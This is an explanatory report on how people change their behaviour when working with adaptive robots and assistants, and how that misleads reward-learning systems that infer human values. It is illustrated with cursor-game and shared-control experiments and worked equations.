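# How people adapt to robots and AI assistants, and why this misleads systems that learn human values

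## Human models, reward learning and what deployment changes

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for estimating what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers use it when nobody can write down the goal. A chess program needs only a score for winning, but there is no formula for a well-cleaned table or a well-scrambled egg, so developers collect examples of people's choices and compute a score that would explain them. This requires a human model, a rule that predicts what a person with given values will do in a given situation. Developers usually fit or assume that rule before the system goes into use. Afterwards, people learn how the system behaves and start to steer, drive, talk and check differently. Their values may not have changed, but the human model is now out of date, and a machine that still uses it to interpret their behaviour will get those values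 wrong.

### From behaviour to values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring people's values from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each outcome as a numerical stand-in for someone's values. The machine then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward function from a record of a person's situations and actions. The basic procedure is to propose a reward function, work out how someone maximising it would behave, compare that with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the function until the fit stops improving. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the many ways of doing this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application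 they know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Nobody behaves exactly like a maximiser, so the loop needs an allowance for inconsistency. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

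$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \, Q(a))$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, which is its immediate reward plus the reward the person expects to follow. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses the action with the highest value. When $\beta$ is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, the person comes to pick the best action nearly every time. Roboticists still use the formula routinely. For example, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies it to whole movements that a person demonstrates to a robot.

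Suppose someone steers a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a desk. Taking the cup around an open laptop is worth 2 to this person, and taking it straight over the laptop is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of steering around the laptop is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. With $\beta = 3$, it is 95%.

A reward learner, meaning any system that estimates a reward function in this way, uses the formula in reverse, so the human model becomes an observation model. If the person steers around the laptop in a share $p$ of trials, the estimated gap in value between the two routes is $\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta$. With $p$ at 73% and an assumed $\beta$ of 1, the estimate is 1, which is the correct gap.

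The inferred gap depends on the assumed $\beta$. If the learner had assumed 2, the same 73% would have yielded a gap of one half. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, a wrong assumption about randomness multiplies the whole reward function by the ratio of the true $\beta$ to the assumed one. The data therefore yield a single number that combines how consistently a person acts with how strongly the person cares. With limited data, a wrong $\beta$ can do harm, even though rescaling the rewards doesn't change the ranking of actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) paired simulated demonstrators at four levels of consistency, from random to optimal, with learners that assumed each of the four levels in turn. The damage depended on both the size of the mismatch and the number of demonstrations the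 learner had.

Interpretations of $\beta$ differ. Economists use the same formula but assume that the person always picks the best option, and that the choice only looks random because the observer cannot see all the reasons for it. Much of machine learning treats the randomness as a property of the person. A low $\beta$ may therefore mean that the person often makes mistakes or that the observer cannot see some of their reasons.

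### Four things behind an action

In the cup example the person knew exactly what the arm would do. Take that away and $Q$ needs unpacking. For a choice in situation $s$ it is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $V(s')$ is the value of being in the next situation, and $\hat{p}$ is the person's belief about which situation will come next. When a machine is present, what comes next depends partly on the machine. Behaviour then depends on four things:

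- the person's values, which are the reward function $r$;
- skill, which $\beta$ summarises crudely;
- the person's internal model of the machine, which is the part of $\hat{p}$ that concerns how the machine will respond;
- the machine policy, the rule by which the machine really does respond.

The machine policy changes the situations the person faces from moment to moment. Over time it also changes the person's internal model, because people revise their expectations when the machine surprises them. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give the example of a newcomer to a robot arm who underestimates its inertia, so the first movements are jerky and imprecise. An observation model that assumes the newcomer understands the arm correctly must treat the jerks as noise or as something the person wanted.

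Changes in the four parts do different kinds of damage. Consider skill first. If practice raises the coffee carrier's $\beta$ from 1 to 3, the share of trips around the laptop rises from 73% to 95%, and a learner that still assumes $\beta = 1$ now estimates the gap in value at 3. The person has become a better operator and appears to care three times as much about the laptop. That is an exaggeration, but it points the right way. (If skill improves on only one part of a task, the relative weights go wrong too.)

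A change in the machine policy can reverse the sign of the inferred preference. Suppose steering around the laptop is worth 2, which is 3 for a safe laptop minus 1 for the effort of the detour, while going straight over takes no effort but is worth only 1 because of the risk. An update then makes the arm avoid the laptop whatever the command. Once the person notices, pushing the stick straight ahead is worth the full 3, because the laptop is safe and the person makes no extra effort. Steering around is still worth 2. The share of trips in which the person steers around falls to 27%, which the old observation model converts into a gap of minus 1. The person now seems to prefer moving the coffee over the laptop as strongly as they used to prefer the opposite, although the reward function and $\beta$ haven't changed. Until the person notices the update, the share stays at 73%, so the error appears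 only as their internal model adjusts.

A human model fitted before deployment does not represent any of this. Its data come from people working alone or with a prototype. Skill is a single constant, and the person's internal model is either assumed to be correct or fixed as it was on the day of data collection. The machine's policy is fixed as whatever the machine did that day, which was often nothing. Because none of the three is a variable, no one has to state the assumption that people behave the same way whether or not the machine is present or adapting. This report calls it the stationarity assumption. It does little harm while the machine only records, but it causes problems once the machine acts where people can notice.

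The assumption is common even in research that models human error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work that improved reward inference by modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes, and notes that all of it treats the person's policy as fixed over time. It adds that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise but does not describe learning. Tian and colleagues similarly criticise earlier studies of driving preferences, exoskeleton gaits and intended goals for treating people's internal models as static. Their own method lets the internal model change at every step but, for tractability, still assumes that the person plans as if the robot will do nothing.

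### Adaptation, value change and drift

Adaptation here means that the machine's behaviour changes how a person behaves but not what they value, as happened with the coffee carrier. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes everyday forms of it. As operators get used to a machine, they become less cautious, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles, and as they come to trust its autonomy, they may give less control input. Co-adaptation means that person and machine adjust to each other at the same time. Value change is a change in how the person evaluates outcomes, represented in the formalism by a different $r$.

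Adaptation and value change are not always easy to tell apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine someone using a film recommender who tries many genres before finding that they like thrillers best. On their account, the viewer was discovering their true reward function $r$, which had not changed. Tian and colleagues include current preferences in the internal model, along with beliefs about physics, and let both change with experience. In one of their examples, an operator switches to a different goal after realising that it is easier to reach. This is adaptation if ease was always part of what the operator cared about, and value change if it was not. The switch looks the same in both cases, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

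Model drift is the growing error of a fitted human model as the behaviour it describes changes. The term doesn't specify the cause, which is a weakness in how statisticians have treated the subject. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, notes that most definitions of drift cover only a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, not which part of the process behind the data caused it. In his simulations, drifts with different causes left different patterns in the data, so it may be possible to tell them apart.

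Much drift has nothing to do with the machine. People drive differently on winter roads, tire by evening, lose or regain strength over months, and follow fashions. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call this intrinsic drift, and they call drift caused by the deployed model performative drift. Both can occur at once, and an ordinary drift detector does not distinguish between them.

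Their remedy is an experiment in which the system temporarily stops using its model on some or all incoming cases and instead assigns predictions by an arbitrary checkerboard pattern, swapping the pattern at intervals. If the incoming data change with the swaps, the predictions must be influencing them. On simulated data streams with no performative drift, the method gave a false alarm in at most 20% of runs. It detected real effects better when each pattern stayed in place longer, and worse when the ordinary model handled more of the cases. The drawback is that people receive arbitrary predictions while the test runs.

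Knowing that a machine caused a change in someone's behavior is not enough to establish whether their values changed. A recommender, for example, can change what someone likes. Behavior can also change without a machine or any change in values, as when a driver brakes earlier on an icy road. A change counts as adaptation only if the machine caused it and the person's values stayed the same.

### The Lucas critique

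Economists met this problem decades earlier. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised how governments used large statistical models of the economy. Analysts would estimate from past data how households and firms respond to income, prices and taxes, then predict a proposed policy's effects by assuming those responses would stay the same. Lucas objected that the estimates describe decisions people made under the old policy, and a new policy changes what it is best for them to do. In his notation, the behavioural parameters are a function $\theta(\lambda)$ of the policy parameters $\lambda$. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. The standard estimates treated any credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to lapse will hurry to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect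 about 4.5 times the standard figure, though he expected a more realistic treatment of investment delays to reduce it somewhat.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors, which let them track the drift well enough to predict the next few quarters. But that accuracy is evidence only about behaviour under the current policy, and choosing a policy requires knowing what people would do under a different one. Similarly, a network may predict steering almost perfectly from records of unassisted drivers, but its accuracy is no guide to how those drivers will steer once a car helps them. More powerful prediction does not solve the problem. *Predictive economics* (2025), which is broadly favourable to machine learning in economics, repeats Lucas's warning for models that ignore underlying structure, especially where people adapt strategically.

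To pass Lucas's test, a reward learner must estimate people's beliefs as well as their preferences. Economists responded to Lucas by estimating both in place of habits, because preferences should survive a change of policy. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car taxes, which had varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. The study estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax, then simulated their choices under a lower one. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same aim, whereas imitation learning copies behaviour without inferring its purpose. But a reward learner that treats the person's internal model as fixed can only explain a change of belief as a change in the reward function. This is how the learned reward in the coffee-carrying example came to favour endangering laptops. Lucas thought people's responses become predictable when policy follows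 a stable rule they understand, but a machine that revises its policy every few weeks gives them no such rule to learn.

### How much research there is

Many studies have examined how people and machines adapt to each other, most of them recent and small. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, searched three databases for papers published before January 2024, found 373 records and tabulated 77 studies. The earliest, from 2002, was a game in which a person and a software character tried to read each other's state of mind. About 65% come from the last five years the review covers. The studies cover rehabilitation devices, brain-computer interfaces, search and rescue, restaurant-service simulations and social robots. They use the terms "co-learning", "co-adaptation" and "mutual adaptation" inconsistently, sometimes for the same thing and sometimes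 for different things.

Of these studies, 69 describe adaptation in both directions. That figure is weak evidence of how often adaptation is mutual, because the reviewers looked for two-way cases and excluded work on motor adaptation. Samples ran from 1 to 200 people, averaging about 20 up to 2019 and 32 since, and 23 of the 77 studies report no participants. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories. Kumar and colleagues single out effectiveness, efficiency, accuracy and learning rates as performance measures, which mostly concern how well the pair did the task. They do not list error in estimates of what the person values.

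## How behaviour can change while the goal stays fixed: a laboratory game

How far adaptation distorts an estimate of someone's values is hard to measure, because normally nobody knows the correct estimate. Researchers can get around this by giving people a goal. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden did this with a computer game in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; final version in *Scientific Reports*, August 2025). They ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Each player moved a cursor to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible, while a hidden machine adjusted its own behaviour. The formula for the bar's height never changed, but players settled on different cursor positions depending on how the machine responded to them.

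### The game

The person's action $h$ is the position of the cursor, from −1 at one edge of the browser window to +1 at the other. The machine's action $m$ is also a single number, which the screen did not show. Together they determine the person's cost:

$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

A cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The bar showed the square root of the cost, which made small differences easier to see when the cost was low. Whatever the machine does, the term $\tfrac{2}{15}h$ raises the cost when the cursor is on the positive side and lowers it on the negative side, so it acts like a mild preference for the negative side. The bar would vanish at $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$, but the person controls only $h$.

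The machine had its own cost, $c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$, which is lowest when both actions are zero. The two goals are therefore neither the same nor directly opposed. For any cursor position, the machine minimizes its cost by copying the person, so that $m = h$.

The first experiment had 14 trials of 40 seconds, and the other two had 20 trials of 20 seconds. Each participant took part in only one experiment, and a session lasted 10 to 14 minutes. In the first experiment, the program reversed the direction of the cursor at random between trials, so memorising a good spot didn't help.

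### Where two players can settle

Game theorists call a settled outcome an equilibrium. Their definitions of it differ in how much each player takes the other's reactions into account.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower their own cost by changing their action while the other's action stays where it is. To find the person's side of it, hold $m$ fixed and look for the cheapest $h$. The cost changes with $h$ at a rate of $h - m/3 + 2/15$, and setting this to zero gives the person's best response:

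$$h = \frac{m}{3} - \frac{2}{15}$$

The machine's best response is $m = h$, and both equations hold only when both actions are −0.2. People settle this way in some physical tasks. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and most pairs ended at Nash solutions. People who played both sides alone, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions instead.

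In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader chooses an action knowing that a follower will then make its own best reply. If the person leads, they choose the $h$ that minimizes their cost once the machine has replied. Because the machine copies, the person is choosing among points where the two actions are equal. Their cost is lowest at +0.2, where it is 0.08, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium.

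In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding rather than to a single action. For example, a company chooses a commission scheme for its sales staff by considering how hard they would choose to work under it. In the cursor game, a machine that leads this way can choose a rule under which the person's best choice also serves the machine's objective.

### Three machines, one goal

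In the first experiment the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers its cost function. It moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its current position towards the person's, 60 times a second. Each player faced seven values of $\alpha$, twice each, in random order. At $\alpha = 0$ the machine stayed at −0.2, and at $\alpha = 1$ it copied the cursor at once. A machine with $\alpha = 0.003$ takes almost four seconds to close half the gap, and one with $\alpha = 0.3$ takes about a thirtieth of a second.

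People's positions were not significantly different from the predicted −0.2 with the stationary machine, or from the predicted +0.2 with the fastest one. In each case they were clearly different from the other prediction. So changing only the machine's speed moved people from one side of the scale to the other, which benefited them.

The shift happens because the machine's speed changes what people learn from a small movement of the cursor. If the machine is slow, the bar at first responds as though $m$ were fixed, and by shrinking it the person reaches the Nash equilibrium. If the machine is fast, it has already adjusted $m$ by the time the person sees the bar change. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift would not happen if people were also doing gradient descent on their own action, because the players' speed does not affect where that process can settle. They reproduced the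 shift in simulations where a simulated person makes a small trial movement, lets the machine respond, and then moves in whichever direction made the bar smaller. People therefore need not have thought about the machine, since trial and error was enough to give them a working internal model of it.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people would react to it. It followed a rule of the form $m = Lh$, where the slope $L$ is how far the machine moves for each unit the person moves. In the second trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to its action. It then estimated the person's reaction by dividing the resulting change in the person's typical position by the change in its own, and switched to the rule that would be best for it if people kept reacting that way. People reacted differently to the new rule, so the machine estimated again, for ten rounds in all.

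In theory this process ends at a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, where each player correctly predicts how the other will react and does the best they can given that prediction. For this game, that means the slope rises from 1 to about 1.35 and the person moves from +0.2 to about +0.28. The machine's estimates of people's reactions matched the theory throughout. By the last round, people's positions were significantly above +0.2 but still significantly short of the predicted point, and the test statistics put the average about two-thirds of the way there. (The preprint's main text calls the shift in positions non-significant, but its own table of tests shows otherwise, and so does the thesis that the first author later based on the work, Chasnov (2024), *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*.)

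This left the machine worse off. At the predicted end point, its cost is about 0.043, up from 0.02 when it copied, while the person's cost falls from 0.08 to 0.06. The machine measured people's reactions accurately and chose the best reply to them, but each new rule changed the reactions it had just measured. It repeated this mistake, which Lucas saw in economic policy, ten times in a few minutes.

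In the third experiment the machine did not model the person. It again followed a rule $m = Lh$, but used a slightly different slope $L$ in the second trial of each pair. It then compared its own costs in the two trials and adjusted $L$ in the direction that had lowered them. $L$ started at 1 and in theory should reach $5/11$, where the person's best choice is 0. The machine's action is then also 0, which is its optimum.

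The value $5/11$ works because it makes two effects on the person's cost cancel when both actions are zero. Moving the cursor slightly to the negative side, which the person prefers, lowers their cost by $2/15$ per unit. But the machine follows, and each unit it moves raises the person's cost by $22/75$. When the machine moves $5/11$ as far as the person does, this increase is also $2/15$ for each unit the person moves, so the person gains nothing by moving. The person is making the best available choice, even though their cost has risen from 0.08 to 0.096.

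People's final positions were not significantly different from zero (p = 0.07), but the evidence for a match is not strong, because the average was still 0.7 standard deviations above zero and the slope stopped a little short of its target. The machine's cost, however, was not significantly different from its minimum. Starting from a different slope gave the same result, and when Chasnov and colleagues moved the machine's optimum to each of nine points on a small grid, people's behaviour shifted to match. All three experiments showed the same pattern of shifts when repeated with costs of a different mathematical form.

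### What a reward learner would infer

Chasnov and colleagues did not apply a reward learner to their data, and they designed their algorithms to avoid estimating the person's cost. But they published the cost function, so we can calculate what a reward learner would have inferred at each predicted end point.

Suppose the learner knows the whole of the person's cost except for the taste term, which it writes as $b\,h$. The correct answer is $b = +2/15$. Suppose also that it makes the stationarity assumption, so it treats the machine's action as a fixed feature of the situation to which the person chose the best response. Then $h - m/3 + b = 0$, and the estimate is

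$$\hat{b} = \frac{m}{3} - h$$

When the machine stays at −0.2, the person plays −0.2 and the estimate is $-1/15 + 3/15 = +2/15$, which is correct. When the machine copies, both actions are +0.2 and the estimate is $1/15 - 3/15 = -2/15$, which gives the person's taste the right strength but the wrong direction. At the machine's optimum, both actions and the estimate are zero. The learner would infer that the person liked the negative side, then the positive side, and then neither, although the formula for the bar never changed.

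The error disappears if the learner takes into account that moving the cursor also moves the machine. With a machine that follows $m = Lh$, the person stops where the direct effect of a movement and its effect through the machine cancel out:

$$h - \frac{m}{3} + b + L\left(\frac{7}{15}m - \frac{1}{3}h - \frac{22}{75}\right) = 0$$

The bracketed expression is how much the person's cost changes for each unit the machine moves. When the machine copies, $L$ is 1 and the bracket is $-4/15$, so $b = -2/15 + 4/15 = +2/15$. At the machine's optimum, $L$ is $5/11$ and the bracket is $-22/75$. Their product is $-2/15$, so $b$ is again $+2/15$.

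| Machine's behaviour | Slope $L$ | Person's action | Machine's action | Inferred taste if $m$ is treated as fixed | Inferred taste if the response is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| Copies the person | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.133 | +0.133 |
| Best reply to its model of the person | 1.35 | +0.276 | +0.373 | −0.152 | +0.133 |
| Steers to its own optimum | 0.455 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.133 |

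From the two equations, the first learner's estimate is in general off by $L$, which is how strongly the machine responds to the person, multiplied by the bracket, which is how much the person's cost depends on what the machine does. There is no error if the machine ignores the person or if its actions don't affect the person's cost. But a useful assistant responds to people in ways that matter to them, so the error is a problem for anyone building one.

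The wrong estimates perfectly fit the behaviour they came from, but they fail when the machine changes. If a copying machine froze at +0.2, the learner that inferred $-2/15$ would predict that the person stays at +0.2, but under the true cost the person would move to about −0.07. The last row of the table shows a more worrying case, in which a machine has led someone to the point that suits the machine. A learner that ignores this influence infers that the person has no reason to be anywhere else, but if the machine were held at zero, the person would move to −0.13.

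A learner that knows the machine's policy can still get the wrong answer, because the person's behaviour depends on the response they have experienced. A slow machine that gradually follows the cursor will eventually match it, so its long-run slope is 1. But people who played against slow machines stayed near the Nash equilibrium, as though the machine did not respond at all. A learner that used the correct long-run slope of 1 for someone at −0.2 would infer a taste of $34/75$, or about 0.45, which is more than three times the true value. To infer the person's taste correctly, the learner needs the slope in the person's internal model, which can differ from the slope in the machine's code.

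### Changing the machine's speed and the display

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, changed both what people could see and how the machine behaved. It tested groups of 30 people in versions of the game where the person, the machine or both had two-dimensional actions. The trials lasted 25 seconds, and the machine used gradient descent at five speeds. The new costs put the Nash equilibrium at −0.25 on each of the person's axes and the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at +0.25.

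The speed effect appeared again when the size of a circle showed people the current cost. They ended near the Nash equilibrium when $\alpha$ was 0.001, near zero when it was 0.01 and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it was 0.1. The intermediate result matters for inference because it means people can end up anywhere between the two equilibria, instead of splitting into those who account for the machine and those who don't. A learner's error will vary with where they end up.

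Another group saw a small heat map around the cursor, a grid of 49 dots in which lighter dots marked positions with a lower cost. The program calculated the map for the machine's current action, so it showed what would happen if the person moved and the machine did not. The lighter dots therefore pointed towards the Nash equilibrium, and people's positions shifted that way at every speed of adaptation. At the middle speed, people's costs went up despite the extra information. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they could not anticipate the machine, and on the colour at the cursor when the machine was fast enough to make the map misleading. They had no eye-tracking data to check this.

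If the display caused the shift, then a designer's change to the screen can make a reward learner wrong about someone's taste even when neither the person's goal nor the machine's policy has changed. The comparison may be flawed, however, because the program took 60 samples a second with the circle but 24 with the heat map. The published algorithm updates the machine once per time step, so if a time step was one sample, the machine was 2.5 times slower in real time for the heat-map group. A slower machine would by itself push people towards the Nash equilibrium.

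### How far the result carries

The cursor game shows that real people's behaviour can reverse while their goal stays fixed. The exact size of the reversal depends on the design. Chasnov and colleagues chose the coefficients so that the equilibria would be far enough apart to distinguish, and a different cost function could produce a smaller error or one that never changes sign. The calculation also simplifies the learner's task by leaving only one number unknown. A single resting position gives a single equation, so a learner that also had to estimate how much the person cares about the machine's action could not do so from one machine policy.

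A person with one cursor and a continuous, exact readout of the cost can find the best position within seconds by moving back and forth. Driving a car or directing a robot arm involves many more dimensions and offers no such readout. Chasnov acknowledges that people may not act optimally in larger, nonlinear problems, and that linear machine policies limit how far the findings apply. People may therefore adapt faster and more completely in these games than elsewhere. Slower adaptation would still be a problem for a system learning people's values, because the system would have to deal with people at different stages of learning.

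The sessions were also too short to show whether people eventually notice that a machine is steering them and start to resist. A player who understood the third machine could change how they responded to influence what it learned, the machine could adapt to that change, and so on without end. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this, and suggest this may be because both the player and the machine have limited computing resources. Players may also have had little reason to try during a quarter of an hour with a shrinking bar.

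Assigning the goal rules out value change as an explanation, provided that people accept the instruction. The close match between their positions and the predictions suggests that most did. But the assigned goal is also the experiments' main limitation, because it leaves out everything that makes real preferences hard to infer, including people's uncertainty about what they want. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) present a machine that finds the person's best outcome without inferring the cost. They call the prescribed cost a key limitation of their work and say they chose it because it left no doubt about what people were trying to minimise.

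Researchers have also estimated people's costs during physical interaction, where nobody assigns those costs. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 people moved their wrists with and without a robot's help while the robot used a game model to estimate their costs. For a typical participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and an error like the reversed taste in the cursor game would be hard to detect without a known cost to compare it with.

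## How people learn to operate a robot that assists them

Under shared control, a robot's motion combines the person's commands with the robot's own. Engineers use shared control for wheelchairs and for robot arms whose users can steer only a few joints at a time. The robot has to guess what the person is reaching for, usually from how they move the joystick. Each push of the joystick therefore both moves the arm and gives the robot evidence about the person's goal. That evidence becomes less reliable as people learn to work with the assistance.

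### From joystick to motion

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, describe a widely used method. The programmer lists the possible goals, say a mug and a bowl, and gives each a value function $Q_g(u)$ that scores a joystick command $u$ by how well it serves goal $g$. In a simple version, a push straight at the object scores 1, a push at right angles to it scores 0, and a push directly away scores −1. After each command the program updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann formula as its observation model:

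$$P(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \propto P(u_t \mid g)\,P(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_{t-1}), \qquad P(u \mid g) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q_g(u))$$

Suppose the mug is straight ahead, the bowl is directly to the right, each starts with a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 1. One push ahead raises the mug's probability to 73%, and three pushes raise it to 95%.

The program then computes a command of its own, $a$. A common choice is to average the best commands for the different goals, weighted by their probabilities. After one push this points about 20° to the right of straight ahead, because the bowl still has 27%. Finally, the program blends the two commands:

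$$\text{motion} = w\,u + (1-w)\,a$$

When the weight $w$ is 1, the person controls the arm directly. When it is 0, the person's commands affect the motion only by changing the probabilities. When it is one half, the arm in this example moves about 10° to the right of where the person pointed it.

The stationarity assumption enters through $P(u \mid g)$. It scores each push as though the person were steering an unassisted arm, even though the arm now moves differently. Javdani and colleagues state outright that they assume people change neither their goals nor their actions because of the assistance. This avoids a circular problem, in which the program must predict a person who is trying to predict the program. (They mention an alternative that estimates how willing a person is to adapt, but found it too expensive to compute for continuous movement.)

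Their method also makes the assumption less likely to hold, because it starts helping before the goal is clear. In their feeding task, an older method that waited until it could predict the goal with confidence gave assistance only 31% of the time. Helping early is useful, but it means almost every command after the first is a response to a robot that is already helping. Blending remains common, according to *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026). *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes systems that predict the target from a person's initial joystick movements or gaze and then guide the robot there.

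A person's deliberate correction can count as evidence for the wrong goal. Suppose a person wants a mug that is straight ahead, with a bowl 37° to the left and a plate 37° to the right. The program assigns the bowl a probability near 1 and pulls towards it, and this pull counts as much as the person's push. To move straight ahead, the person must push 37° to the right, directly at the plate. That push scores 1 for the plate and 0.8 for the mug, so five of them multiply the plate's odds against the mug by $e^{5 \times 0.2}$, or about 2.7, even though the person is steering correctly towards the mug.

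Exploratory movements cause a similar error. When someone wiggles the stick just to see how the arm responds, the formula still treats each wiggle as evidence that they are aiming for whatever lies in that direction. People are most likely to do this at the start, and some systems predict the target from those initial movements.

### Popping bubbles with help

*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) describes two studies that tested whether people change their steering. In the first, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a screen. The ball crossed the window in well under a second, so precise control was hard. Everyone played for a minute at each of three levels, in an order that varied between people: direct control ($w=1$), assistance ($w=0.5$) and "guided autonomy" ($w=0$). People popped more bubbles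 with more assistance, as is usual in shared-control studies.

After each game the players described their strategies, and two raters sorted the answers into themes. An answer could fit several.

| Theme in the player's answer | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control of the ball | 15 | 10 | 4 |
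| Aiming at clusters | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot's lead | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With assistance, many people steered towards a group of bubbles and left the fine movement to the program. Under guided autonomy, some concluded that their key presses hardly mattered and held one key down. A goal-inference program would infer from this that they consistently wanted whatever lay in that direction.

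The keyboard records fit these accounts. Aronson and Short added up how far each player's steering direction turned during a game. Players turned most under direct control, less with partial assistance, and least under guided autonomy, with significant differences between all three levels. The share of time they spent pressing keys fell only under guided autonomy, so a designer who monitored only that share would have missed the change in how people steered with partial assistance.

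The turning measure alone cannot show that players changed strategy. Assistance puts the ball in different places and removes bubbles sooner, so a player who followed the same rule for choosing keys would still press different ones. The players' own descriptions make it much more likely that they really did change their rule. These descriptions also suggest that a model of the player fitted to unassisted play would be wrong within a minute of switching the assistance on.

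### Reaching for cups against a pull

The second study tested whether people could cope with assistance that worked against them. Aronson and Short put a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of candy. The program's list of goals contained three arbitrary points around the cups instead of the cups themselves, so its "assistance" pulled the arm away from what people wanted. Thirty people gave usable data, each making eight attempts without practice beforehand.

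Everyone started with equal weights for the person and the program, and succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts, or 35%. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. The easier level gave the person a weight of 0.8 and halved the robot's speed, while the harder level gave the person 0.2 and raised the speed by half. The published totals also allow the first-round successes to be divided among the groups:

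| Successes in first four attempts | People | First round | Level in second round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 16 | 9 of 64 (14%) | Easier | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Two | 9 | 18 of 36 (50%) | Unchanged | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Three | 5 | 15 of 20 (75%) | Harder | 10 of 20 (50%) |

These rates do not isolate the effect of the pull, because the level depended on earlier success and changed the speed as well as the weight. To measure the effect of practice, Aronson and Short compared the first two attempts in each round with the last two. People made a small gain, averaging 0.3 successes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). Thirteen people improved by one success, thirteen did not change and four lost one. The nine people who stayed at the same level did no better in the second round than in the first. They may have had to learn again, because the program's false goals changed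 position between rounds.

Aronson and Short argue that success proves adaptation, since steering as if in direct control would let the pull carry the arm away. This seems too strong. A person who pushes back towards the cup whenever the arm drifts can cancel some of the pull without learning anything about it, and at the easier level the person's command had four times the program's weight. The study also had no direct-control condition for comparison. People's reports of what they did are better evidence. Several found places where the arm would hover above a cup almost by itself, and started the descent from there. Nobody had designed these places into the system, so people had to discover them. One person first moved the arm around to see how it responded.

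The researchers chose simple tasks so that people could learn within minutes, and they say the results cannot prove that people adapt to assistance in every task. Many participants had watched others before taking their turn, so the study did not control their prior experience. The researchers regard the study as a demonstration that people can override conflicting assistance, not as a precise measurement of how people adapt.

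### Assistance as part of what the person controls

Aronson and Short propose treating assistance as another part of the machine that the person has to learn, like the inertia of the robot arm, rather than as a stand-in for the person's intentions. The assistance has an internal state, the probabilities of the person's possible goals, and a rule for how commands change that state.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, worked out what this part of the machine is like to operate. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so with logarithms it becomes addition. Leaving out a constant shared by all the goals, the log-probability $\ell$ of a goal follows

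$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the log-likelihood of the latest command if that were the goal. Engineers call this an integrator: it adds up everything it has received and forgets nothing. In the example with the mug ahead and the bowl to the right, each push ahead adds 1 to the mug's lead. Someone who pushes ahead twenty times and then decides on the bowl must push right twenty times just to bring the program back to even odds. During that time the program's command still favors the mug.

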